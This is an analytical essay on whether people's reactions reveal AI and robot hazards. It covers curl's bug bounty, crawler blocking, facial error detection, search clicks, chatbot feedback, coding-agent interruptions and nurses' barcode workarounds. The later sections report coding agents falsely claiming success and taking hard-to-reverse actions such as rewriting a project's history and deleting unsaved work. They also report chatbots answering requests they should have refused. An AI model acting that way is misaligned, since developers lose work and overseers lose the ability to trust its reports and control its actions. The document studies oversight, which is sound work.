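The bounty encouraged such reports even when they were almost always wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone uses AI to write 100 reports in a day, and two of them describe real flaws that earn the sender $1,000 each. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 100 hours to find two flaws. Ending the bounty removes the sender's reward without changing the AI's error rate.

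Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks AI can be useful for finding bugs. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, his slides for a talk that February, Stenberg (2026) wrote that AI "gives us the worst and the best - simultaneously". He blames the people who send in whatever the software produces. An analyst who treated curl's decision as a measure of AI's accuracy would miss both the good reports and the role of the bounty payments.

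Before ending the bounty, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Lawyers could also lie on Judge Starr's certificates, although lying to a court is riskier than lying in an anonymous bug report.

The burden on maintainers can still create danger, because a real flaw may go unfixed for longer while they work through false reports. Stenberg's slides also list another danger, which is that attackers can use the same tools to find and exploit flaws. That wouldn't show up in the reports, because attackers have no reason to tell curl what they find.

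### Blocked crawlers and shopping agents

Stenberg's slides include two of the reasons why websites might block AI. AI crawlers, programs that copy web pages for AI companies, can overload a site with requests. People also dispute whether those companies are taking other people's work without paying for it. Neither complaint implies that AI systems built from the copied pages are dangerous.

The conditions under which a site owner would admit an AI crawler help to show why the owner blocks it. An owner worried about traffic should accept a crawler that makes fewer requests, and one worried about copyright may accept payment or a licence. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge for access. A publisher that will admit a crawler for a fee probably isn't blocking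 it because it thinks the crawler is dangerous.

Shopping agents are a harder case because safety and competition both matter. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and putting customers' data at risk. Perplexity said Amazon was bullying a competitor and protecting its advertising income. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, and shoppers see fewer advertisements when an agent goes straight to the cheapest product for them.

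Amazon may be genuinely concerned about security even if it also wants to keep a rival out. A security audit could help distinguish the two motives. If Amazon admitted agents that passed and applied the same standard to its own assistant, safety would be a more convincing explanation. If it rejected every outside agent regardless of the results, we could infer little about Comet's hazard from the block.

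### A test for counterparty signals

A counterparty's reaction reveals the most about hazard when the counterparty bears the loss if the system causes harm, can observe what the system does, and would not act the same way towards a harmless rival.

| Reaction | Bears the loss? | Observes the conduct? | Same towards a harmless rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer excludes all generative AI | Yes, without the exclusion | Rarely | Yes |
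| Insurer sets a price after testing a system | Yes | Yes | No, it should charge less |
| Injured person claims against Waymo | Yes | Usually only the crash | Probably not |
| Lawyer exposes an invented case | Through the client | Yes, in the filing | No |
| curl ends its bounty | Yes, in wasted time | Yes, in the reports | Yes, good reporters lose the money too |
| Amazon tries to keep out a shopping agent | Partly | Partly | Quite possibly |

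The first two conditions often apply to different organisations. An AI developer can observe its model's behaviour better than anyone else, but contracts pass most of the losses to its customers. OpenAI's standard business terms, for instance, generally limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that pays $20,000 a year and loses $1 million because of a model's mistake could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI. The firm or its insurer would bear the rest, although the insurer may not know which model the firm uses. Copyright claims are an exception, because OpenAI and several other developers agree to cover customers against them.

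A counterparty that bears the loss and can observe the system may still have reasons not to act. A hospital might keep using a faulty diagnostic tool because replacing it is expensive, and its insurer might keep the premium low to avoid losing the hospital as a client. The absence of a restriction is therefore evidence of safety only if we know the counterparty would have acted on the hazard.

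## Can a robot detect its errors from people's faces and movements?

A robot can sometimes detect its own mistake from people's reactions. This works best when the mistake is obvious and the software has learned how those people react. With strangers, most of the tested systems do little better than guessing. In conversation, people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, and even human observers can't reliably tell from their faces that they noticed.

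If the method worked, it would also help measure hazard, because software could count winces and startled looks in places where nobody swerves, overrides anything or complains.

### From a camera to a decision

A robot that drops a cup may register only that its gripper opened as planned, while anyone nearby can see the broken cup. In *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, a review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) propose using people's reactions as a sensor. These reactions can reveal errors the robot misses, but only if people recognise them.

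Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, built a detector that works in four steps:

1. Two cameras film the person, and the software uses whichever has the clearer view of the face.
2. Three times a second, the software measures the strength of 17 facial movements, such as raising the eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth.
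3. A small neural network scores each set of measurements. The score is 0 if the face shows no reaction to an error, and otherwise a number up to 1 that depends on how confident the network is.
4. The software adds up the last 11 scores, which cover 3.67 seconds. If the total is at least 6, it reports an error.

The last step filters out twitches. Each score is at most 1, so a person has to react for about 2 seconds before the total can reach 6.

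To collect reactions, the researchers had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta. The arm placed one box correctly and then dropped another, as the researchers had secretly programmed it to do. All 23 people noticed, and they reacted after half a second on average. The detector typically took a little over three seconds, which is fast enough to start a repair but too slow to stop the box from falling.

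The researchers left four people out of the training data because two showed no visible reaction and two reacted to almost everything the robot did. For the other 19, the detector caught every error but also gave 0.61 false alarms per trial, roughly one every two minutes. At that rate, if a robot made one mistake an hour, the detector would give about 30 false alarms for each real one. The false alarms came from reactions to other things the robot did, such as putting an object down correctly. When the researchers tried the detector on the two people who had shown no visible reaction, it missed both errors.

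They then tested it on five new people, who taught the arm to sort pipes, and it missed 4 of 15 errors. This is better than most results for new people, perhaps because these participants stood close to a robot they had just taught and had little else to look at.

### Do stronger reactions mean worse errors?

Reactions would be more useful if their speed or strength showed how serious an error was. *Flexible Robot Error Detection Using Natural Human Responses for Effective HRI* (Stiber, 2024) summarises a 2020 experiment by Stiber and Huang in which more severe errors drew faster and more intense reactions, which escalated over time. The experiment had only seven participants, so it justifies further study but can't provide a scale for converting reactions into severity.

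The pipe-sorting test fits this pattern only partly. Its participants rated the severity of each error from 1 to 7:

| Type of error | Severity rating | Reaction time | Length of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, such as dropping a pipe | 4.0 | 0.3 s | 7.5 s |
| Conceptual, such as using the wrong bin | 3.8 | −0.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Failing to pick up a new object | 4.6 | 0.5 s | 13.8 s |

The errors that people considered most severe drew the longest reactions, but people were also slowest to start reacting to them. With five participants, the differences in speed could easily be due to chance. Speed also depends on how predictable an error is. The negative time for conceptual errors means that people reacted before the researchers were certain the error had begun, probably because the arm was visibly heading for the wrong bin. Similarly, a reaction may last longer because the error itself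 takes a long time to unfold.

### Familiar faces and strangers

The best-known collection of such reactions is the Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) dataset. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, showed people 46 short clips online while their webcams recorded their faces. In 40 clips a person or a robot failed at something, and in the other six the task went well. The researchers kept 2,452 recordings from 54 people and trained a neural network to classify single frames. They labelled the frames in three ways and trained a separate model on each:

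| Which frames counted as reactions | Score with the same people in training | Score with new people |
|---|---|---|
| Those in which researchers saw a reaction | 95% | About 50% |
| Every frame from six failure clips, compared with six successful ones | 95% | 64% |
| Those after the moment of failure, compared with those before | 90% | About 50% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the scores near 95% are little evidence of how well the models would work with a stranger. They may also overstate how well the models read a familiar face. In the second method, every frame of a recording has the same label, so a model that recognised the recording by its lighting or the person's posture could be right without reading the expression.

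The 95% for hand-labelled frames is also limited because it measures how well the model recognises that someone is reacting, whatever the cause. The researchers note that the model would also need examples of people reacting to things other than failures, so that it could learn to ignore those reactions.

Researchers have since repeated the test on new people. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used recordings of 45 people from the dataset, nine of whom the organisers kept for testing. With failures and successes weighted equally, the organisers' own model scored 50.4%, about what guessing would score. Raw accuracy would have been misleading, because a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 87%, the share of test recordings that showed reactions to failures. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers'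 low baseline on at least one task.

In another part of the competition, people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. When the organisers' model compared a person who expected a bad ending with one who expected a good ending, it correctly identified which was which only 56% of the time. Even a perfect score would only have shown that the model could detect what people expected, which may differ from what happened.

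Better cameras help somewhat. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a neckband with two infrared cameras that point up at the chin and cheeks. Software reconstructs the whole facial expression from these images. Participants watched 30 clips in a laboratory, 20 of them showing failures, and the researchers analysed data from 25 people:

| Training data | Neck cameras | Ordinary camera with face tracking |
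|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| 5% of the person's own data | 84.7% | 78.8% |

About 58% of the frames were neutral, so a program that labeled every frame "no error" would score about 58%. For new people, the neck cameras improved on that by about 8 percentage points and the ordinary camera by about 3. The system already had some data on these new people, because each had spent about five minutes copying facial movements so that the software could learn to reconstruct their expressions.

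The model needed only 5% of a person's data, about 15 seconds of video, to reach 84.7%. But the researchers drew those seconds at random from the person's recordings, so the model had probably seen other moments from many of the clips it was tested on. Training on a person's reactions to some clips and testing on their reactions to others would be more convincing.

A factory robot that works with the same few people every day could plausibly learn to read their faces, but a delivery robot mostly passes strangers, few of whom would wear a neckband.

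### Mistakes that people notice but don't show

In most of these studies, the researchers assume that a failure they planned or showed in a clip also counts as a failure for the person watching. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) asked participants to identify the mistakes themselves. Forty people each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. It sometimes interrupted, said too much, left something out or made an irrelevant comment. After each reply to the robot, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought it had made a mistake. They marked 27% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

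The researchers trained several models to identify these exchanges from video of the participants. Given one exchange with a mistake and one without, the best model ranked them correctly 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

To check whether the model was at fault, they trained the same kind of model on short clips of people looking obviously confused or neutral, taken from an online library. It ranked the clips correctly 78% of the time. That figure is rough because the test used only about 28 clips, but the model could evidently recognise confusion when a face clearly showed it.

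People did no better on the conversations. Seventeen raters watched 20 exchanges without sound, six of which contained a mistake according to the participant. The raters were right 56% of the time, but answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. They said "mistake" for 50% of the exchanges with a mistake (s in the reaction-rate equation) and 41% of those without (f). The raters agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so the difference between those two rates may be luck.

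Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often don't communicate to a robot that they have noticed a mistake. They suggest several reasons. Participants probably expected mistakes, which had no consequences for them. They could also report a mistake with the button, so they had less need to frown, and the robot never responded to frowns. Some of these reasons may not apply outside the laboratory. For example, a cook might look more alarmed if a mistake were about to ruin dinner.

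Results from a workplace are only a little better. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 23 employees who talked to a robotic well-being coach over four weeks. Annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the employee looked awkward, including confused or uncomfortable. We calculate from the published totals that employees looked awkward for about 35% of the time the robot was making a mistake and 14% of the rest. At those rates, doubling the time the robot spent making mistakes would have raised awkwardness only from about 17% to 21% of the total time. These figures miss awkwardness that began just after a mistake ended, so they may understate the link.

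The organisers' models did slightly better than chance on new people. Their model for robot mistakes was 71% accurate, but the robot made no mistake during 83% of the test recordings, so a model that never reported a mistake would have been more accurate.

The following year's competition added the words people spoke. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, collected 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both of which used large language models. The systems made 414 errors, judged against how they were designed to behave, and people did not react to all of them. The organisers' model, which two teams outperformed, used facial movements, tone of voice and a transcript. Its published scores imply that it caught 34 of 86 errors in the test recordings and gave 163 false alarms, so about one alarm in six was correct.

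### Smiles, grimaces and helping hands

People are more expressive when a robot fails in front of them at a physical task. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for about three weeks and recorded 39 visits by 49 people, alone or in groups. The robot made 43 errors, some planned and some not, and people reacted to 42 of them. The researchers identified these reactions by studying the video around each error, so an automatic detector would probably find fewer.

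Many of the reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong. Converted from percentages, the counts for some of them were:

| Behaviour | Errors that drew it (of 43) | Visits in which it occurred outside errors (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 26 | 24 |
| Laughing | 15 | 13 |
| Shocked expression | 10 | 1 |
| Grimacing | 9 | 0 |
| Freezing | 6 | 0 |
| Helping the robot | 19 | 0 |

A program that treated every smile as a sign of failure would have caught 26 errors and given false alarms in at least 24 visits. Smiles were still more frequent per minute during errors, because an initial reaction lasted about 9 seconds, while a visit lasted more than five minutes. A program that relied on grimaces would have given no false alarms in this study, but it would have missed 34 of the 43 errors. Helping was the best single sign of an error, although some people who tried to help caused new errors.

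Smiles are also an unreliable sign that a robot is performing correctly. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration*, had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. People smiled about twice as often when the robot got a sequence wrong as when it got it right. Some seemed amused by the first mistake and less so by later ones. Head shakes were a much clearer sign of error, at 0.21 per incorrect sequence and 0.01 per correct one.

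The dancers' teachers also differed greatly in how expressive they were. Three displayed hardly any of the behaviours the researchers counted, even when they had identified a mistake. The average person displayed about 32, and one displayed more than 77. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away during a dance, then told the robot it had done the dance correctly. If an operator moved a robot from an expressive team to a reserved one, the robot would appear to have improved.

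Reactions also depend on whether people are alone or in a group. At the coffee robot, groups said something informative, such as what had gone wrong, in response to 96% of the errors, while people on their own did so for 15%. Groups also talked far more about other things, which would make their useful comments harder for software to pick out.

People's attention affects how quickly they react. Visitors to the coffee robot took about 19 seconds on average to react to its errors, compared with half a second when the arm dropped the pasta. They used their phones in 38% of visits. In almost half of the visits with more than one error, people lost interest and, for example, looked at a phone or walked away. A robot that fails often may therefore get fewer reactions per failure.

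People may keep reacting to a robot for a while after it is repaired. Of the people who returned to the coffee robot, 43% reacted when it succeeded at something it had failed at before. One said, "oh it worked this time". A program that counted leaning in and talking as signs of failure would have recorded that success as another error.

### Surprises and hidden hazards

Faces are better evidence of surprise than of danger. Some visitors thought the coffee robot was making errors when it gripped cups tightly, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser and took two cups at once, but all three actions were intentional or harmless. The designers had the robot use two cups so that a full one wouldn't be too hot to hold. Treating puzzled looks as signs of error would have recorded this safety feature as a fault.

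People may laugh at a dangerous failure if nobody gets hurt. The BAD clips include a drone flying into a grill, which might have burned someone if it had landed a metre away. Viewers at home were in no danger, and Bremers and colleagues found that some smiled or laughed at failures while others looked worried. A viewer's expression may depend more on their sense of humour, or their sympathy for whoever failed, than on how much harm was possible.

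A neutral face is just as ambiguous, because the person may be unexpressive, distracted or used to the problem. If a robot arm swings close to a worker's head every day, the worker may stop flinching even though the arm is still dangerous.

The worker may also be unable to see the hazard. An arm with a broken emergency stop looks normal until someone presses the button. A robot that explains a recipe without saying to boil the kidney beans could make people ill, but a listener who doesn't know the recipe has no reason to look confused. For hazards like these, the detection rate s is close to zero, however good the cameras are.

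Stiber proposes combining facial reactions with records of the task and reports from the people involved. This should help with ambiguous expressions, because a smile means something different if the log shows that the robot has just dropped a cup. Someone would still have to test the emergency stop to find out that it is broken.

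## What do rephrasing, interruptions and workarounds reveal about software?

When people rephrase a request, interrupt a program or find a way round it, they show its developer where it may have failed them. But the frequency of these reactions is a poor measure of hazard, because most are about wasted time, and people seldom react to faults they can't see, such as a security hole in a program that otherwise works.

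Unlike a robot that watches people's faces, software can record every click and request, so its developer knows the exposure. The developer still has to work out why someone clicked, tried again or gave up.

### Clicks on search results

Much of the early research on implicit feedback was about web search, where a click suggests that a result looked useful. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions using Google and tracked their eyes as they read the results. Other people judged how relevant each result looked.

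The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. For some students, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results. The average position of a clicked result then moved from 2.7 to 4.0, so relevance did affect what people clicked.

However, people favoured links near the top over more relevant ones they had also looked at, which the researchers call trust bias. The researchers also found a quality bias, where the clicks a result gets depend on how good the other results are. The group that saw the reversed order was small, with usable eye-tracking data from only five people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

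Position also affects how many people see a result. Suppose a quarter of the people who look at a page in the results click on it. If 80% of searchers look at it when it is in first place, it gets clicks in 20% of searches, but if only 12% look at it in sixth place, it gets clicks in 3%. The page is equally useful in both places, so the difference comes entirely from exposure.

Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are better evidence of which result people prefer than of how good any result is. People tend to read from the top, and those who clicked on the third result had already looked at the second 83% of the time. A click on the third but not the second therefore suggests that the third looked better, though both could still be bad. A follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that such comparisons are also reasonably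 accurate across a series of searches in which someone keeps rewording the query.

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so its users have no other result to choose. If they trust that answer the way people trusted Google's top link, they may accept a bad one without leaving any sign that it was bad.

### Rephrased requests to voice assistants

Voice assistants have no list of results to click on, so their developers looked for signs of failure in what people said next. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), a paper about Amazon's assistant Alexa, gives an example in which Alexa transcribes a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find this. Some customers try again, pronouncing the name more carefully, some give up, and others ask for pop music instead.

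Customers who try again provide both a failed request and a version that works. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020) describes how researchers collected such pairs from requests to control lights and other household devices, choosing cases where the first request ended in an error and the next one succeeded. A model trained on the pairs could then learn to rewrite failed requests into ones that work.

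Some of the pairs were misleading because the customer had changed their mind or moved on to a new command. The researchers kept these in the training data so the model would also learn when to leave a request alone.

*A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) calls any request that leaves a customer dissatisfied a "defect". The paper had to separate defects that better language understanding could fix from those with other causes, such as a song that isn't available.

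*Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) reports that a later version of this approach reduced defects by up to 31% compared with an earlier method, and that Amazon used it in six languages.

Rephrasing helps to correct individual errors, but customers also rephrase fewer requests when they become less patient and give up, even if Alexa fails just as often.

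Pairs that begin with an error message also leave out requests that Alexa carries out wrongly without reporting a problem. For example, a customer might ask it to turn off the heater, and it turns off the lamp instead. She may notice at once, but the mistake is more dangerous if she has already left the house, because she may not realize the heater is still on.

### Feedback in chatbot conversations

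Chatbot users often explain what they dislike about an answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every message that users sent after their first request in 109 conversations from two public collections. People were mainly testing chatbots in one collection and using them for everyday tasks in the other. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback on the chatbot's previous answer, and praise was rare.

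This doesn't mean that more than half of the answers were wrong, because negative feedback included requests for missing details, such as a label on a chart axis, as well as corrections of errors. Later messages also come only from people who continue the conversation. People who are happy with the first answer may leave, and so may people who believe a false one.

The feedback was difficult to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

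Newer models are better at detecting users' objections, at least when the users are programmers. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions with coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands for a developer. They used GPT-5.4 to find cases where the developer had corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these cases to be genuine.

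Reaching that accuracy required a second pass, which discarded 46% of the cases from the first, partly because the model had flagged behaviour that the developer never complained about. Software that searches for people's reactions can therefore introduce false alarms.

Praise isn't a reliable sign of safety either. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, and some encouraging it to continue with a harmful task. These users got what they wanted, but any harm could fall on someone outside the conversation.

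### Does feedback help to fix an answer?

Feedback might help developers find and repair faults even if it is a poor measure of hazard. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, with or without the complaint to guide it. They then trained smaller models on the rewritten answers.

The results were mixed. Using the content of the complaints raised one small model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but its score on a test of longer, more complex questions fell from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that training a model to guess what users left unsaid may make it worse at following clear instructions.

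Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies in how researchers score the answers. They also had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, but checked whether each revision dealt with the user's complaint. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback made a large difference:

| Model that revised the answer | Issue resolved without feedback | Issue resolved with feedback |
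|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% |
| Small | 26% | 53% |

They then asked a strong AI model to choose the better of the two revisions. When only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, so it often preferred an answer that still contained the problem. The researchers found that revisions made without feedback tended to improve style more than content, and they think this swayed the judge.

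The figures from real conversations warrant caution because a second AI judge decided whether each issue was resolved. When people checked 63 of its decisions, agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this measure of resolution an approximation. A model also scores better on it for doing what the user asked, even if the user was mistaken.

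An experiment with planted errors is more convincing. The researchers took good answers to difficult questions and inserted one mistake in each, for example by swapping cause and effect. The large model fixed 86% of the mistakes on its own and 96% with feedback. Human checks of the resolution scores gave a much better kappa of 0.81. When only the revision made with feedback was correct, the AI judge chose it 55% of the time.

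The planted errors also show that a bare objection helps somewhat in finding a fault, but less than an explanation does. The small model fixed 49% of the errors without help, 60% when the user said only that something was wrong, 66% when the user described the problem, and 81% when the user explained the solution.

So a company that replaced its users' complaints with an AI reviewer could lose information that the reviewer doesn't have. But the company still shouldn't count every complaint as a fault. In a study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback would apply to anyone asking the same question. A typical exception is when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan.

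That filter is useful for deciding what to change for everyone, but it doesn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. If the same person had mentioned a nut allergy, her complaint would still be personal, but ignoring it could put her in hospital.

### Interrupting and approving a coding agent

A mistake by a coding agent can do more damage than a bad answer, because the agent can delete files or change a live website. The user can approve each action in advance, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

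Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

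Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, but they also approve more of its actions automatically. Anthropic attributes both patterns to a change in how people supervise. New users check actions one by one and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. Taken alone, the interruptions might suggest that experienced users had found the agent more dangerous than they expected, and the automatic approvals might suggest that they had found it safer.

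Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions with each of two users. The first user reviews every action, refuses 20 of the harmful ones in advance and interrupts 5 more. The second approves everything automatically and interrupts 15. The agent is equally hazardous in both cases, but the second user interrupts it three times as often and stops fewer harmful actions in total, 15 compared with 25.

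Many interruptions don't involve a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude assigned these reasons, so some may be wrong, but they suggest that a large share of interruptions provide little evidence about hazard.

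Users also have less need to interrupt an agent that often stops to ask questions, so the number of interruptions depends partly on how often it asks. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite among developers who had agreed to share their sessions publicly, with Claude Code asking for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 4.5%.

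Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would lead to more interruptions even if their habits stayed the same. Nor does this group include developers who tried the agent, disliked it and left. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Abandoned sessions can be important evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests. Users who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions without getting any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If novices tended to leave when experts would have corrected the agent, counting interruptions could make the agent look better with novices than with experts.

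Users' approvals are just as hard to interpret, because people can click "approve" without checking the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in a trial. Anthropic was promoting an automated check to replace manual approval, so it had a reason to emphasise these figures. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual.

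Since August 2026, that automated check has been the default on most of Anthropic's plans, so a later rise in the share of sessions without manual approval could reflect the new default more than greater trust.

Interruption counts are more useful when a company also measures results. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, the fall could just as well have meant that staff had become inattentive.

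### Frequent objections and hidden faults

Most objections to a coding agent come after it has finished a turn, so interruption counts miss them. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, ten times as often as they interrupted it.

The rate of these objections was about the same whether the agent wrote none of the final code, some of it or nearly all of it. The rate of security flaws was not. The researchers ran a program that searches for known types of flaw, and counted the new ones in each change to the code:

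| Who wrote the code | New flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 0.47 |

Code written almost entirely by an agent introduced about four times as many flaws per line as code written by people. A developer can see that a button doesn't work, but may not know that the same page lets an attacker read private files. The detection rate s in the reaction-rate equation could be close to zero for such flaws, even though users object to nearly half of what the agent does.

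Developers may choose to let agents write particular kinds of program, and an automatic search can flag harmless code, so only an experiment with the same tasks could show how much of the difference is due to the agent. But the result still shows that security can differ greatly while the rate of objections stays steady.

Tang and colleagues examined the consequences of the agents' mistakes in 16,118 cases where a developer visibly objected. In 90.5% of them, the only consequences were wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 cases, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history and deleting the developer's unsaved work. The model that graded the damage matched human experts only 64% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain.

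The agents did little lasting damage, possibly because developers were watching them, so the hazard may still have been considerable. In 91% of the cases with a logged outcome, the agent corrected its mistake only after the developer objected. If those developers had left the agents to work overnight, the same mistakes could have caused more harm.

How far the damage spread also varied with the setting. Developers objected about 2.6 times as often per message when they used an agent inside a code editor as when they used one from the command line. But when command-line agents caused damage, it extended beyond the immediate code or task in 41% of cases, compared with 16% in editors. Command-line agents more often publish software or change outside services. Fewer objections can therefore go together with wider damage, though the developers and tasks also differed, so this doesn't show that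 one kind of agent is safer.

The rate of objections fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents are a plausible reason, but developers may also have begun to check less. Over the same period, false reports of success made up a growing share of the cases. These are especially hard to measure from reactions, because a developer has less reason to look for a problem when an agent reports that all the tests passed, and only the false reports that someone catches are counted.

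### Barcodes on carts and doorframes

Developers may never hear about workarounds. The best-known study of them looked at hospitals that used barcodes to prevent medication errors. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the computer checks that they match the prescription.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff and analysing records of overrides. They found 15 types of workaround. Nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to carts, scanners, doorframes or their own belts. Some scanned the drugs for several patients in advance and carried them all on one cart.

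The researchers also found 31 types of causes, many of them mundane. Wristbands were missing, soaked or chewed, and drug labels were torn or smudged. Scanners ran out of battery or lost their wireless connection. Some drugs had no barcode, and in an emergency staff might have no time to scan.

A nurse may scan a copy of a patient's wristband kept on the cart because the hospital's wristbands don't survive normal use. In this case the workaround reveals a dangerous design, since the system may delay a drug the patient needs if she can't scan the band.

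The workaround also creates a danger. If the cart holds barcodes for six patients, she can scan the right barcode while standing beside the wrong bed. The computer will then confirm that she has the right patient, even though the scan is meant to catch this mistake.

A different nurse might use the copy even when the wristband works, to avoid waking the patient or walking across the room. She has bypassed a useful safeguard, and her behaviour is only weak evidence that the system is badly designed.

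Hospital records can't easily distinguish these cases, and may not show any of them. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses overrode the system's warnings for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. But a nurse who scans a copy of a barcode doesn't have to override anything, so the computer records an ordinary successful scan.

Suppose 5% of wristbands stop working and nurses override the system each time. The override rate rises by about 5 percentage points, and a manager might investigate. If the nurses instead keep copies of the wristbands on their carts, the override rate returns to normal, but the risk of treating the wrong patient increases.

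To find the reason for a workaround, the hospital could fix one likely cause on a few wards. If nurses given new, waterproof wristbands for their patients stop using copies, the old wristbands were probably the reason. If they continue, the hospital should look at how long scanning takes or how many patients each nurse has. Someone would have to watch the nurses to see whether they still use copies, since the scanning records look the same either way.

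### Workarounds to AI tools

Developers work around coding agents in a similar way. Tang and colleagues could identify a mistake only if the developer mentioned it in the conversation. They point out that developers often fix small errors directly in their editor, so the data under-represents these errors. Developers are more likely to complain to an agent when it ignores an instruction. The most common complaints may therefore be about mistakes that are hardest to fix by hand.

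Comparing what the agent wrote with what the developer kept can reveal silent corrections. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in the final version, and that people removed about 30% of it. Some of these deletions fixed problems that no one complained about. Others removed working code that was no longer needed, such as a temporary test, so the deletion rate is not an error rate.

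Permission requests have led to another kind of workaround. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. Such rules are broader than they look, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of sessions also began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

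Developers who do this remove a safeguard, and an agent that runs without checks can do damage before anyone notices. But the workaround also reveals a design problem, because if people approve 97% of requests, most of the interruptions are probably unnecessary, like the drug alerts that doctors learned to ignore. The safeguard was also weaker than it appeared, since the testers caught so few dangerous commands. A fairer measure of the added danger would compare the damage done on similar tasks with and without permission requests.

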